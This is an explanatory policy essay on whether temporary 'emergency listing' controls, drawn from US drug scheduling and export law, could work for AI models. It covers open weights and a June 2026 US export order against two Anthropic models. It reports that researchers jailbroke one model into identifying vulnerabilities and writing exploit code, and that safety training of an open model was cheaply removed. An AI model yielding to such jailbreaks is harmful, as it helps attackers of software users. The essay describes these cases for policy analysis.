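# Can emergency listing work for AI capabilities that spread on release?

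## How emergency listing works for drugs and chemicals

Emergency listing means adding an item to a control list quickly and for a limited time, before officials finish the full assessment that permanent control requires. Governments developed it mainly for drugs. A new synthetic drug can spread while officials are still gathering evidence, so a temporary order controls it in the meantime. The US Congress created this power in 1984, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) still uses it regularly. US export-control officials have a similar power for new technologies.

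Governments face the same gap with artificial intelligence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while officials who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm. A temporary restriction seems to resolve this, because an authority can act first and finish its assessment afterwards. But AI models are files, not physical goods like drugs, so how well such a restriction would work for them depends on why it works for drugs.

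### One temporary drug order, step by step

US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The ordinary route into a schedule is slow. Under section 811 of Title 21 of the US Code, the Attorney General must ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation, weigh eight factors and hold a formal rulemaking with the opportunity for a hearing. If the health department recommends against control, the Attorney General may not control the drug.

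Section 811(h) lets the Attorney General, who has delegated the task to the head of the DEA, put a substance straight into schedule I after finding that this is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA has to consider only three of the eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. It looks at actual abuse, diversion from lawful trade, and clandestine manufacture, import and sale. It can leave questions about the drug's pharmacology or capacity to cause dependence until later. The procedure is fast partly because the DEA points to harm that has already begun and does not have to predict it.

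An order against seven nitazenes, a family of potent synthetic opioids, shows the stages. The DEA issued a notice of intent, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2021), on 7 December 2021. It then had to wait at least thirty days before issuing the order and consider any comments from the health department. The order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2022), appeared on 12 April 2022 and took effect the same day. Four months is quick for drug regulation, though hardly immediate, and it seems fairly typical. A later order on seven other nitazenes took about as long, from notice on 26 June 2025 to taking effect on 15 October.

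Everyone who handles the drug then becomes subject to schedule I controls and to administrative, civil and criminal sanctions. The October order (DEA, 2025) covers manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters, researchers, people who teach with the substance or analyse it, and anyone who possesses it. Lawful work with the drug requires a schedule I registration, and a laboratory that holds stock without one must surrender it or transfer it to someone who is registered. Section 811(h) excludes judicial review, so a manufacturer cannot go to court to block the order. A defendant can still contest it in a criminal trial, as the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

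The order lasts two years. The DEA may extend it by up to one year, but only while proceedings for permanent control are under way. (Before 2012 the limits were one year and six months.) The deadline evidently mattered for the nitazene order, which was due to end on 12 April 2024. On 11 April, the DEA extended it for three of the seven drugs, butonitazene, flunitazene and metodesnitazene, and proposed to control them permanently (DEA, 2024). It dealt with the other four in separate actions. A final rule permanently listed the three in October 2024, nearly three years after the notice (DEA, 2024).

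The DEA still uses this power. Its temporary order on bromazolam, a sedative, runs until 16 March 2028, according to the agency. In June 2026 it gave notice that it would list O-desmethyltramadol, an opioid that the body also produces from the painkiller tramadol, on or after 24 July (DEA, 2026). The notice also covers the drug's isomers, esters, ethers and salts, so a seller cannot escape the order by making a trivially different form of the same molecule.

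### The slower route for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the global treaty banning such weapons, also has schedules, but it has no emergency procedure for changing them. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. At the time, the schedules did not name the Novichok agents.

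Under Article XV of the Convention, a member state proposes a change to the schedules, the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons evaluates it, and the organisation's Executive Council makes a recommendation. If any member objects within ninety days, the decision goes to the conference of all members. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made their proposal in October 2018, and Russia put forward its own list. The conference adopted two decisions on 27 November 2019, one from each proposal, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They were the first additions to the schedules since the Convention came into force in 1997.

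The delay was less dangerous than it sounds. The Convention bans every toxic chemical that someone holds for use as a weapon, whether or not a schedule names it, so the Salisbury attack was already a violation. Listing added duties to declare the agents and to admit inspectors. US drug law depends much more heavily on the list, because the DEA's power to restrict a new drug comes mostly from putting it there. (Prosecutors can reach some unlisted variants through a separate law on drug analogues.)

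### What listing achieves for drugs

A temporary order ends open trade in the drugs it names and gives police and customs officers grounds to seize them. Its effect on use is harder to establish. The DEA links three of the seven nitazenes listed in 2022 to at least 46 toxicology cases in the United States between January 2021 and April 2023. That period runs from fifteen months before the order to twelve months after it, and the total does not separate earlier cases from later ones. It is evidence that the drugs were harming people, but it is little help in judging the effect of listing them.

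The evidence on replacement is better, though also circumstantial. The DEA temporarily listed seven nitazenes in April 2022, two more in July 2024, another two in August 2025 and seven more in October 2025. That makes eighteen members of one drug family in three and a half years. Some of the variants are closely related. The 2022 order included N-pyrrolidino etonitazene, in which a small ring replaces one part of the etonitazene molecule. The 2025 orders covered versions of metonitazene, protonitazene and isotonitazene with the same change.

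Chemists seem to have responded to each listing by switching to drugs it didn't cover. But some of the later drugs may have been circulating before the DEA listed the earlier ones, and laboratories may have become better at detecting them. The sequence therefore doesn't show how many of the eighteen would have appeared without any listing. A government can also list a whole class at once, as the DEA did with fentanyl-related substances in February 2018, but nitazenes have a different chemical structure and fell outside that class.

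It is therefore fair to hold AI restrictions to a modest standard. Listing a drug raises the cost and risk of supplying it and pushes at least some suppliers towards something else. An AI restriction that did as much would work about as well as drug listing, even if a determined group eventually got round it.

### Four conditions, and how AI meets them

Even that modest result depends on four conditions:

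- **Identification.** A chemist can test a powder and establish which molecule it contains.
- **Finite stock.** Users consume the drug, and what police seize does not come back, so the existing supply shrinks.
- **Inspectable supply.** New supply has to come from manufacturers, importers and couriers, and officials can license, search or arrest them.
- **Provable possession.** A bag of powder and a laboratory report are evidence in court.

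Drugs meet these conditions imperfectly, because new variants are harder to identify and inspectors miss hidden laboratories. How well AI meets them depends heavily on what a developer releases, and distinguishing the cases requires a few terms.

An AI model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the architecture, the plan by which the numbers combine, together make up the entire working model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send questions and get answers over the internet without receiving the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A published method is a paper, code or training recipe from which others can build a capability themselves.

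**Hosted models** meet the conditions better than drugs do. The provider knows which version it is running, users hold no stock of the model, and all future supply passes through one company. Proof of possession hardly matters, because an official can check whether the service still responds. This is why a US order in June 2026 could take two Anthropic models away from every user at once. Cutting off access stops users from collecting more answers, but they keep the ones they have saved. With enough saved answers, they can train another model to imitate the original, a process called distillation.

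Emergency listing works far worse for **open weights**. A computer can identify an unmodified copy of a listed file by calculating a short fingerprint and comparing it with the listed one. But further training, or just rounding the model's numbers to save memory, changes the fingerprint and can leave most of the capability intact. An authority could write its order to cover modified versions, much as the DEA covers salts and isomers. It would then need a test for when a modified model still counts as the listed one, and there is no test for that as settled as a chemical formula.

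The stock of open weights never shrinks, since running a model does not use it up and every holder can make more copies. After release, supply no longer depends on the developer. Inspectors can still check large download sites, but a private transfer between two people may leave no trace they can find. Investigators may find the weights on a seized computer, but they have no practical way to show that someone has deleted the last copy. US export rules add a legal obstacle. According to Harvard Law Review, they contain an exception for widely disseminated software, and a developer could argue that it covers weights already available to everyone.

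The same weights are much easier to control before release. While the developer keeps them on its own machines, the holder is known, the copies can be counted, and an order to the company can stop a planned publication. That control depends on the developer's security, because thieves could copy the weights first.

In theory, **published methods** fit emergency listing worst. Two research groups can describe the same idea in different words and different code, so an authority would have to list what a method does, and that description might easily cover ordinary research. Reading a method does not use it up, and possessing one is close to just knowing it. An authority can inspect authors, journals and code-sharing sites before publication, but afterwards any reader could pass the method on.

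Turning a published method into a working AI model still takes data, skill, time and computing power. Nitazenes are a rough parallel. Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba described them in the late 1950s, but they became a notable part of the illicit market only around 2019. The US schedules control the molecules but not the chemistry papers. The corresponding approach for AI would be to restrict models built from a paper without restricting the paper itself. That would depend on officials finding the builder in time.

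### A temporary export list, and its one use on AI software

The United States has already used emergency listing on a piece of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's controls on commercial exports, created a temporary class called the 0Y521 series in 2012. The Y is a placeholder for the type of item: 0C521 covers materials, 0D521 covers software, and 0E521 covers technology (know-how). Commerce can add an item, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, if the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy justifies control. Unlike the DEA, BIS doesn't need evidence that anyone has been harmed.

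On 6 January 2020 BIS listed software for analysing satellite and other geographic imagery. As BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) sets out, the entry covered programs for training a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of AI model suited to images, that had four features together. A program had to:

1. give users a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles or houses, as examples to train on;
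2. standardise the scale, colour and rotation of the examples;
3. train the network on them;
4. use the trained network to find the same kind of object in new images.

Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with a narrow exception for US government agencies. The rule applied from the day of publication, and the public could comment until 6 March.

The entry was precise, so it was easy to apply but also easy to avoid. It did not cover a program without a graphical interface, however well that program found vehicles. BIS's control also did not extend to the technology needed to develop, produce or use the software, as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's export office told its staff in *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*.

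A 0Y521 listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the US government has asked the relevant international group to adopt the same control. For any extension beyond three years, a senior Commerce official must formally find that it serves national security or foreign policy. In this case the group was the Wassenaar Arrangement, where governments coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government submitted its proposal within the first year, but the pandemic prevented a formal meeting in 2020 and cut short discussions in 2021. BIS extended the control each time, and gave these reasons in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

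The proposal never won consensus, and the control expired in January 2023, according to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* page. Under the 2020 rule, an item that leaves the class without a permanent entry returns to the general category of goods that are covered by export law but not named on any list. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of temporary listings, still included the entry in June 2026, more than three years after it expired.

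BIS does not estimate whether the control kept the software from anyone, so the case cannot show whether emergency listing works on software. It does show that a temporary control can expire because other governments have not agreed to a permanent one. On the same page, BIS counts 46 controls on emerging technologies that came through international groups, and only this one that the United States imposed alone. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a student note in a Berkeley law journal, finds that US controls on AI software have covered only niche, closed-weight products, and argues that agencies have held back because many broader controls would be ineffective.

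## Three answers to whether it can work for AI

The geospatial software that BIS listed in 2020 was a niche product. By July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which are far more widely used. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 came close enough to the best US models to rattle Silicon Valley.

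The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges policymakers not to prohibit open weights. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Willison (2026) put the number of signatory companies at 235. They include Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Google, and OpenAI joined later. Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement Anthropic published.

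Amodei also opposes a ban. He differs from the signatories mainly in wanting compulsory safety tests before any sufficiently capable model comes out. Officials who favour restrictions think a government can usefully restrict a model even after its release. The dispute was more about bans and testing than emergency listing, but each position implies an answer to whether emergency listing could work.

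### Listing after release can still bind

The lawyer Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, the places that much of the activity has to pass through. The obvious candidates are companies that host models, cloud providers, commercial users and suppliers of computing chips. With those as the targets, the argument runs:

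1. A powerful model needs more computing power than most people own. Many users of an open-weight model therefore go through a company that hosts it, or rent machines to run it.
2. Hosts, cloud providers and businesses have premises, bank accounts and customers, so a government can order them to stop and penalise them if they refuse.
3. Few companies supply the most advanced chips, and export law already covers their products.
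4. A restriction can be useful without reaching every copy, as long as it makes the capability harder or slower to get for a good share of the people who would misuse it.
5. An authority can therefore list an open-weight model after release and still have an effect, provided it directs the order at these companies.

The first premise has some support. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests on to many models. All of those requests went through an intermediary that an order could name. But the figure covers only OpenRouter's traffic, so it can't show how many people run copies of these models on their own machines.

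US export law already applies to some of these companies. National Law Review warns businesses with exposure to it that how they work with a Chinese model can put them at risk of a violation. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, points out that export controls have also spread from chips to remote cloud computing, which can give a foreign customer advanced computing power without any hardware crossing a border.

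The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* summarises a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban on Chinese open weights. This is close to how the DEA lists drugs. Naming individual models leaves the harmless ones available, which limits the harm a mistaken order can do. But users could move to a retrained version or a similar model that the order doesn't name, the same kind of replacement that followed the nitazene orders.

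Amodei argues that a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse, because anyone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack is unlikely to be a legitimate US business. He concludes that it would mostly protect US AI companies from competition. This objection is strong against a ban that binds only commercial users, but weaker against an order to hosts and cloud providers, since a criminal without suitable hardware may depend on them as much as a business does.

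How much weaker depends largely on the model's size. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free software that now lets people run compressed versions of open-weight models on ordinary computers. An order to cloud providers would hardly affect these versions. It could matter a good deal for a model that needs a rack of specialised chips, at least until someone makes a smaller version that is nearly as good.

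Even sympathetic writers claim only modest benefits for this approach. An essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, says export controls may delay a rival and make the most advanced AI harder to reach, but are unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases and networks of developers have spread the technology around the world. Another Just Security article recommends judging open models one by one, and warns that export controls on them would do little about misuse inside the United States. An authority worried about domestic attackers would also need power over domestic hosts.

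### Restriction has to come before release

For people who hold the second view, the important decision comes before anyone can download the weights. Their argument is:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
2. Users can remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with the model afterwards.
3. A sufficiently capable model could help someone carry out a devastating cyberattack or biological attack. An authority that waits for the first attack has waited too long.
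4. Tests before release can show whether a model has such capabilities.
5. Sufficiently capable models should therefore go through tests before release, and an authority should be able to hold back a model that fails.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Bengio and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, both treat the release of weights as irreversible, and even Microsoft concedes this in its letter.

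For the second premise, Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the provider of a hosted model can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a user, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The provider loses all of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. Removing safeguards is also cheap. In one experiment they cite, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

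Licence terms are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts that people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited military use.

The third premise rests more on forecasts than on experience. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not happened by July 2025, when they wrote. They argue that this is no evidence of safety, because capabilities are advancing so quickly. That is reasonable for a capability that has only just appeared, but if models have had a capability for several years without such misuse, that should count as some evidence of safety.

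Testing is probably the weakest part of the process. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of a released model reveals little about the versions that others later make from it. They use this to argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models, but it also limits what a test before release can prove. A model may refuse every dangerous request in the developer's laboratory and comply after an afternoon of retraining. Testers of open-weight models therefore have to try removing the safeguards before measuring what the model can do. Toh and Jain do ask for evidence that safeguards survive such an attack.

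Their proposal also contains something close to emergency listing. They sort AI systems into three tiers, from broadly accessible models for education to the most capable systems, which would go only to vetted organisations and never be downloadable. Until a system is shown to meet its tier's safety requirements, it either gets the narrowest access in that tier or goes provisionally into the next stricter one.

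As with a temporary drug order, the restriction applies while the assessment is unfinished. But the DEA has to find an imminent hazard before it can list a drug, whereas here the developer has to show that the system is safe, and the restriction can last until it does. A time limit would make the restriction more like a drug order and would put pressure on the regulator to decide. However, if the deadline passed without a decision and the developer published the weights, the authority couldn't regain the control it had the day before, which is a problem the DEA doesn't have.

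Özcan and colleagues describe two ways to give limited access to models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Developers could let only researchers with verified credentials download a model, much as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let researchers work with it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Either option would let outside experts examine a model during a temporary restriction. The first is riskier because a single researcher could leak the downloaded copy.

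Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks, where alignment means whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. The industry proposals he welcomes in his statement would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. In an earlier essay, according to the law professor Rozenshtein, Amodei called for a government power to stop or discourage the release of any model that outside assessors judge too dangerous. Such a power would support a deployment hold, which is a temporary ban on releasing a finished model or widening access to it. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

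Kimi K3 gives some idea of how little time there might be for a hold. Moonshot released the model eleven days before the date by which it had promised to publish the weights. An authority with power over the company could have used those days to test the hosted version and postponed publication of the weights if the results were alarming. The US government had no such power over a Chinese company.

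US domestic policy also has a gap. The government's voluntary pre-release review of AI models apparently doesn't cover open-weight models. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that it should, and attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new trade group. If the second view is right, the review excludes the models for which early review would be most valuable, since open weights, unlike a hosted model, can't be withdrawn if a problem emerges later.

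China has since taken a step towards acting first. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, some of them in AI, to its export-control catalogue. While it decides on the final list, exporters must register any export of these technologies beforehand, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This interim requirement took effect at once, but it does not temporarily ban the exports.

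The second view allows many open models. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says testing should determine whether openness adds risk in a given case. Özcan and colleagues say most systems can probably stay open and existing models don't need to be withdrawn. They also admit that some models might become too capable to open safely in any form, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

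Amodei's larger concession is that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Otherwise, an authority could hold back its own country's models while an equally dangerous one came out elsewhere. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in keeping AI from helping people build biological weapons.

Amodei's commercial interest also deserves some weight, since open-weight models compete with Anthropic's products. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Both could be true if the lobbying was for narrower measures, such as stopping Chinese companies from distilling US models, which he openly supports.

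### Restriction delays the wrong people

The third view starts from a different measure of danger. A release can be dangerous in absolute terms and still change little if people could already do the same harm by other means. Its supporters therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. They argue:

1. An authority should judge a release by its marginal risk.
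2. Capable attackers, such as governments and well-funded criminal groups, can usually find a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them the restricted capability. A restriction costs them little.
3. Defenders mostly obey the law, so security teams, universities and small companies lose access and have fewer easy alternatives.
4. Restriction also leaves the best models with a handful of providers, and a breach or failure at any one of them can affect a great many people.
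5. An authority should therefore restrict a model only when it has evidence of substantial marginal risk, and governments should put more of their effort into defence.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out the method behind the first premise. An analyst names a specific threat, then establishes how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then gives evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk the open model adds, estimates how easily defenders could deal with it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

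Phishing, in which an attacker writes a message to trick someone into handing over a password, is an example. A model may write a very convincing message, but the attacker still has to get it past an email filter and persuade the victim to enter the password on a fake site. If filters and login checks stop phishing attacks as often as before, the marginal risk is low.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar position that year. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if the evidence changed (recounted by Toh and Jain). Both findings show that evidence about the models of 2024 was thin at the time, but an authority can't use them to judge how much risk the much more capable models of 2026 add.

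A marginal-risk test can miss risk that builds up over several releases, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases might each add a small risk beyond the previous model, and each would pass, even though the tenth would have looked alarming compared with the tools available before the first. An authority can reduce this problem by fixing the baseline at an earlier date, but then it has to explain what restricting the tenth model would achieve while the ninth remains available.

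Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader case for defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They favour resilience, which means making society better at preventing and absorbing harm whoever has a powerful model, over nonproliferation, which means trying to limit who gets one. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce, and that relying on it concentrates power and leaves people exposed when it fails. Many of the defences they have in mind are downstream of the model, such as the filters and login checks in the phishing example.

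In its letter, Microsoft makes the same case for open weights in cybersecurity. It argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It adds that open weights let many teams look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Microsoft asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Under that standard, an authority could rarely use emergency listing against a danger found only in testing.

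Amodei answers that the balance between attack and defence depends on the field, and the letter discusses it only for cybersecurity. Software companies can sometimes release a fix within days of learning about a flaw. Amodei worries that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example of fast defence is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The letter's argument about defenders is therefore much more persuasive for cyberattacks than for pandemics.

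Another argument within the third view concerns people who can't train large models. According to research that Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the graphics chips commonly used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters. For most other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to run advanced AI without depending on a foreign provider. Gomes expects that if governments restrict downloads without offering an alternative, people will turn to unofficial channels and to providers outside Western regulation, where overseers can see less.

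His evidence for this displacement is indirect. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. US prosecutors have broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. These examples show people evading restrictions, which makes displacement plausible, but they don't measure what happens when a government restricts a model's weights, or how many people give up rather than evade a restriction.

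Gomes does not want uncontrolled release. He says the benefits of open weights are inseparable from their risks, because downloading a model can free a country from a foreign provider but also lets users remove the safeguards. He would build controls into chips, which could keep tamper-resistant records of large training runs and limit unapproved work. This puts him closer to the first view than his paper's title suggests, because he too relies on the supply of computing power. But replacing existing chips with ones that have these controls could take years, which would be far too slow for an emergency.

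Nathan Lambert is a researcher who builds open models, and his newsletter, Interconnects AI, signed Microsoft's letter. In 2025 he started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) to persuade the United States to build leading open models of its own, because developers were increasingly building on Chinese ones. By this reasoning, a restriction that mainly slows US open-weight developers would push even more users towards models that US authorities can't control.

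Many of the companies behind the letter would profit from what they are asking for. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many signatories would like to weaken the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI, as The Decoder notes. The long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that the risks are small, though the signatories' interests don't make their arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't make Amodei's wrong.

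The third view doesn't rule out every restriction either. The marginal-risk test would support one if a model gave attackers something that they couldn't get elsewhere and that defenders couldn't counter. An authority might well need to impose it quickly, before a comparable model appeared. Supporters of this view would demand better evidence than the DEA needs for a new drug, and they expect few models to meet the test.

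### Where the three views disagree

All three views accept that nobody can recall published weights, and Amodei and the letter's signatories both oppose a ban on open weights as a category. Whether emergency listing can work for AI turns on six narrower questions:

1. What can an authority withdraw? The first view needs a large share of an open-weight model's use to stop when hosts and cloud providers drop it.
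2. How much time does a restriction gain, and for whom? The answer depends on substitution time, which is how long a given actor needs to obtain a substitute. A delay of a few months could be valuable if defenders can use it, and harmful if it holds them up more than attackers.
3. Can anyone recognise a dangerous capability before release? The second view depends on tests that find it in time. If they often miss it, a hold will let dangerous models through, and if they raise too many false alarms, it will delay safe ones.
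4. Will the levers hold? Developers would have to notify an authority early enough, obey a deployment hold and keep the weights secure while it lasts. An authority might also limit the computing power available to train or run a model, but it would have to know who was using the machines.
5. Can a restriction cover methods? The July argument was almost entirely about weights. Holding back one set of weights may achieve little if a published paper or training recipe lets other developers build the same capability.
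6. Do outsiders defeat the rule? A developer or government that stays outside an agreement can release a comparable model. Amodei takes this as a reason to seek global testing, and supporters of the third view take it as a reason to prepare for the release.

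## Withdrawing a hosted model: the US order of June 2026

A hosted model should be the easiest kind of AI to withdraw. The US government tried this in June 2026, when it put two Anthropic models under export control three days after their release. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all users worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

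### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers to stop people using it for attacks. These are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too.

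Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that it refused.

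At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to have a licence to send either model to any country or to provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The term "foreign person" covers people inside the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's staff.

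Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available. Technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and talks continued daily.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", whom he listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's own foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again too, but Fable 5 stayed under control. The government had therefore cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, apparently because it knew who would be using it. (OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, only to customers the government had approved.)

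Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier which, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
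- to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share the new safeguards for testing;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic was already doing some of this work. It is unclear how far the government made the commitments a condition of lifting the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick noted in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. Anthropic's post mentions no penalty for breaking the commitments.

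### A licence letter to one company

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

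Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations in Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, is very close to emergency listing. It comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

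Neither fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person, including citizens of US allies. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that public reports about the models gave Commerce some factual basis for the risk, but says that using this rule to require licences worldwide is unprecedented.

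In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed section 4817's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public before it treated the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He explained that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the process used for licences. His answer explains BIS's usual practice but doesn't settle what section 4817 requires.

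### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The deeper legal objection is that Anthropic wasn't exporting anything. Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the model to them.

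BIS's record supports this objection. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided the customer received no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. The House seems to have shared this view, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Commerce would hardly need if it already had that power.

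Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because of how export law treats ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving that runnable version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make that a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a hosted model one.

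Rozenshtein suggests a better reply, based on the model's answers. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building such a tool, those instructions might be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received them.

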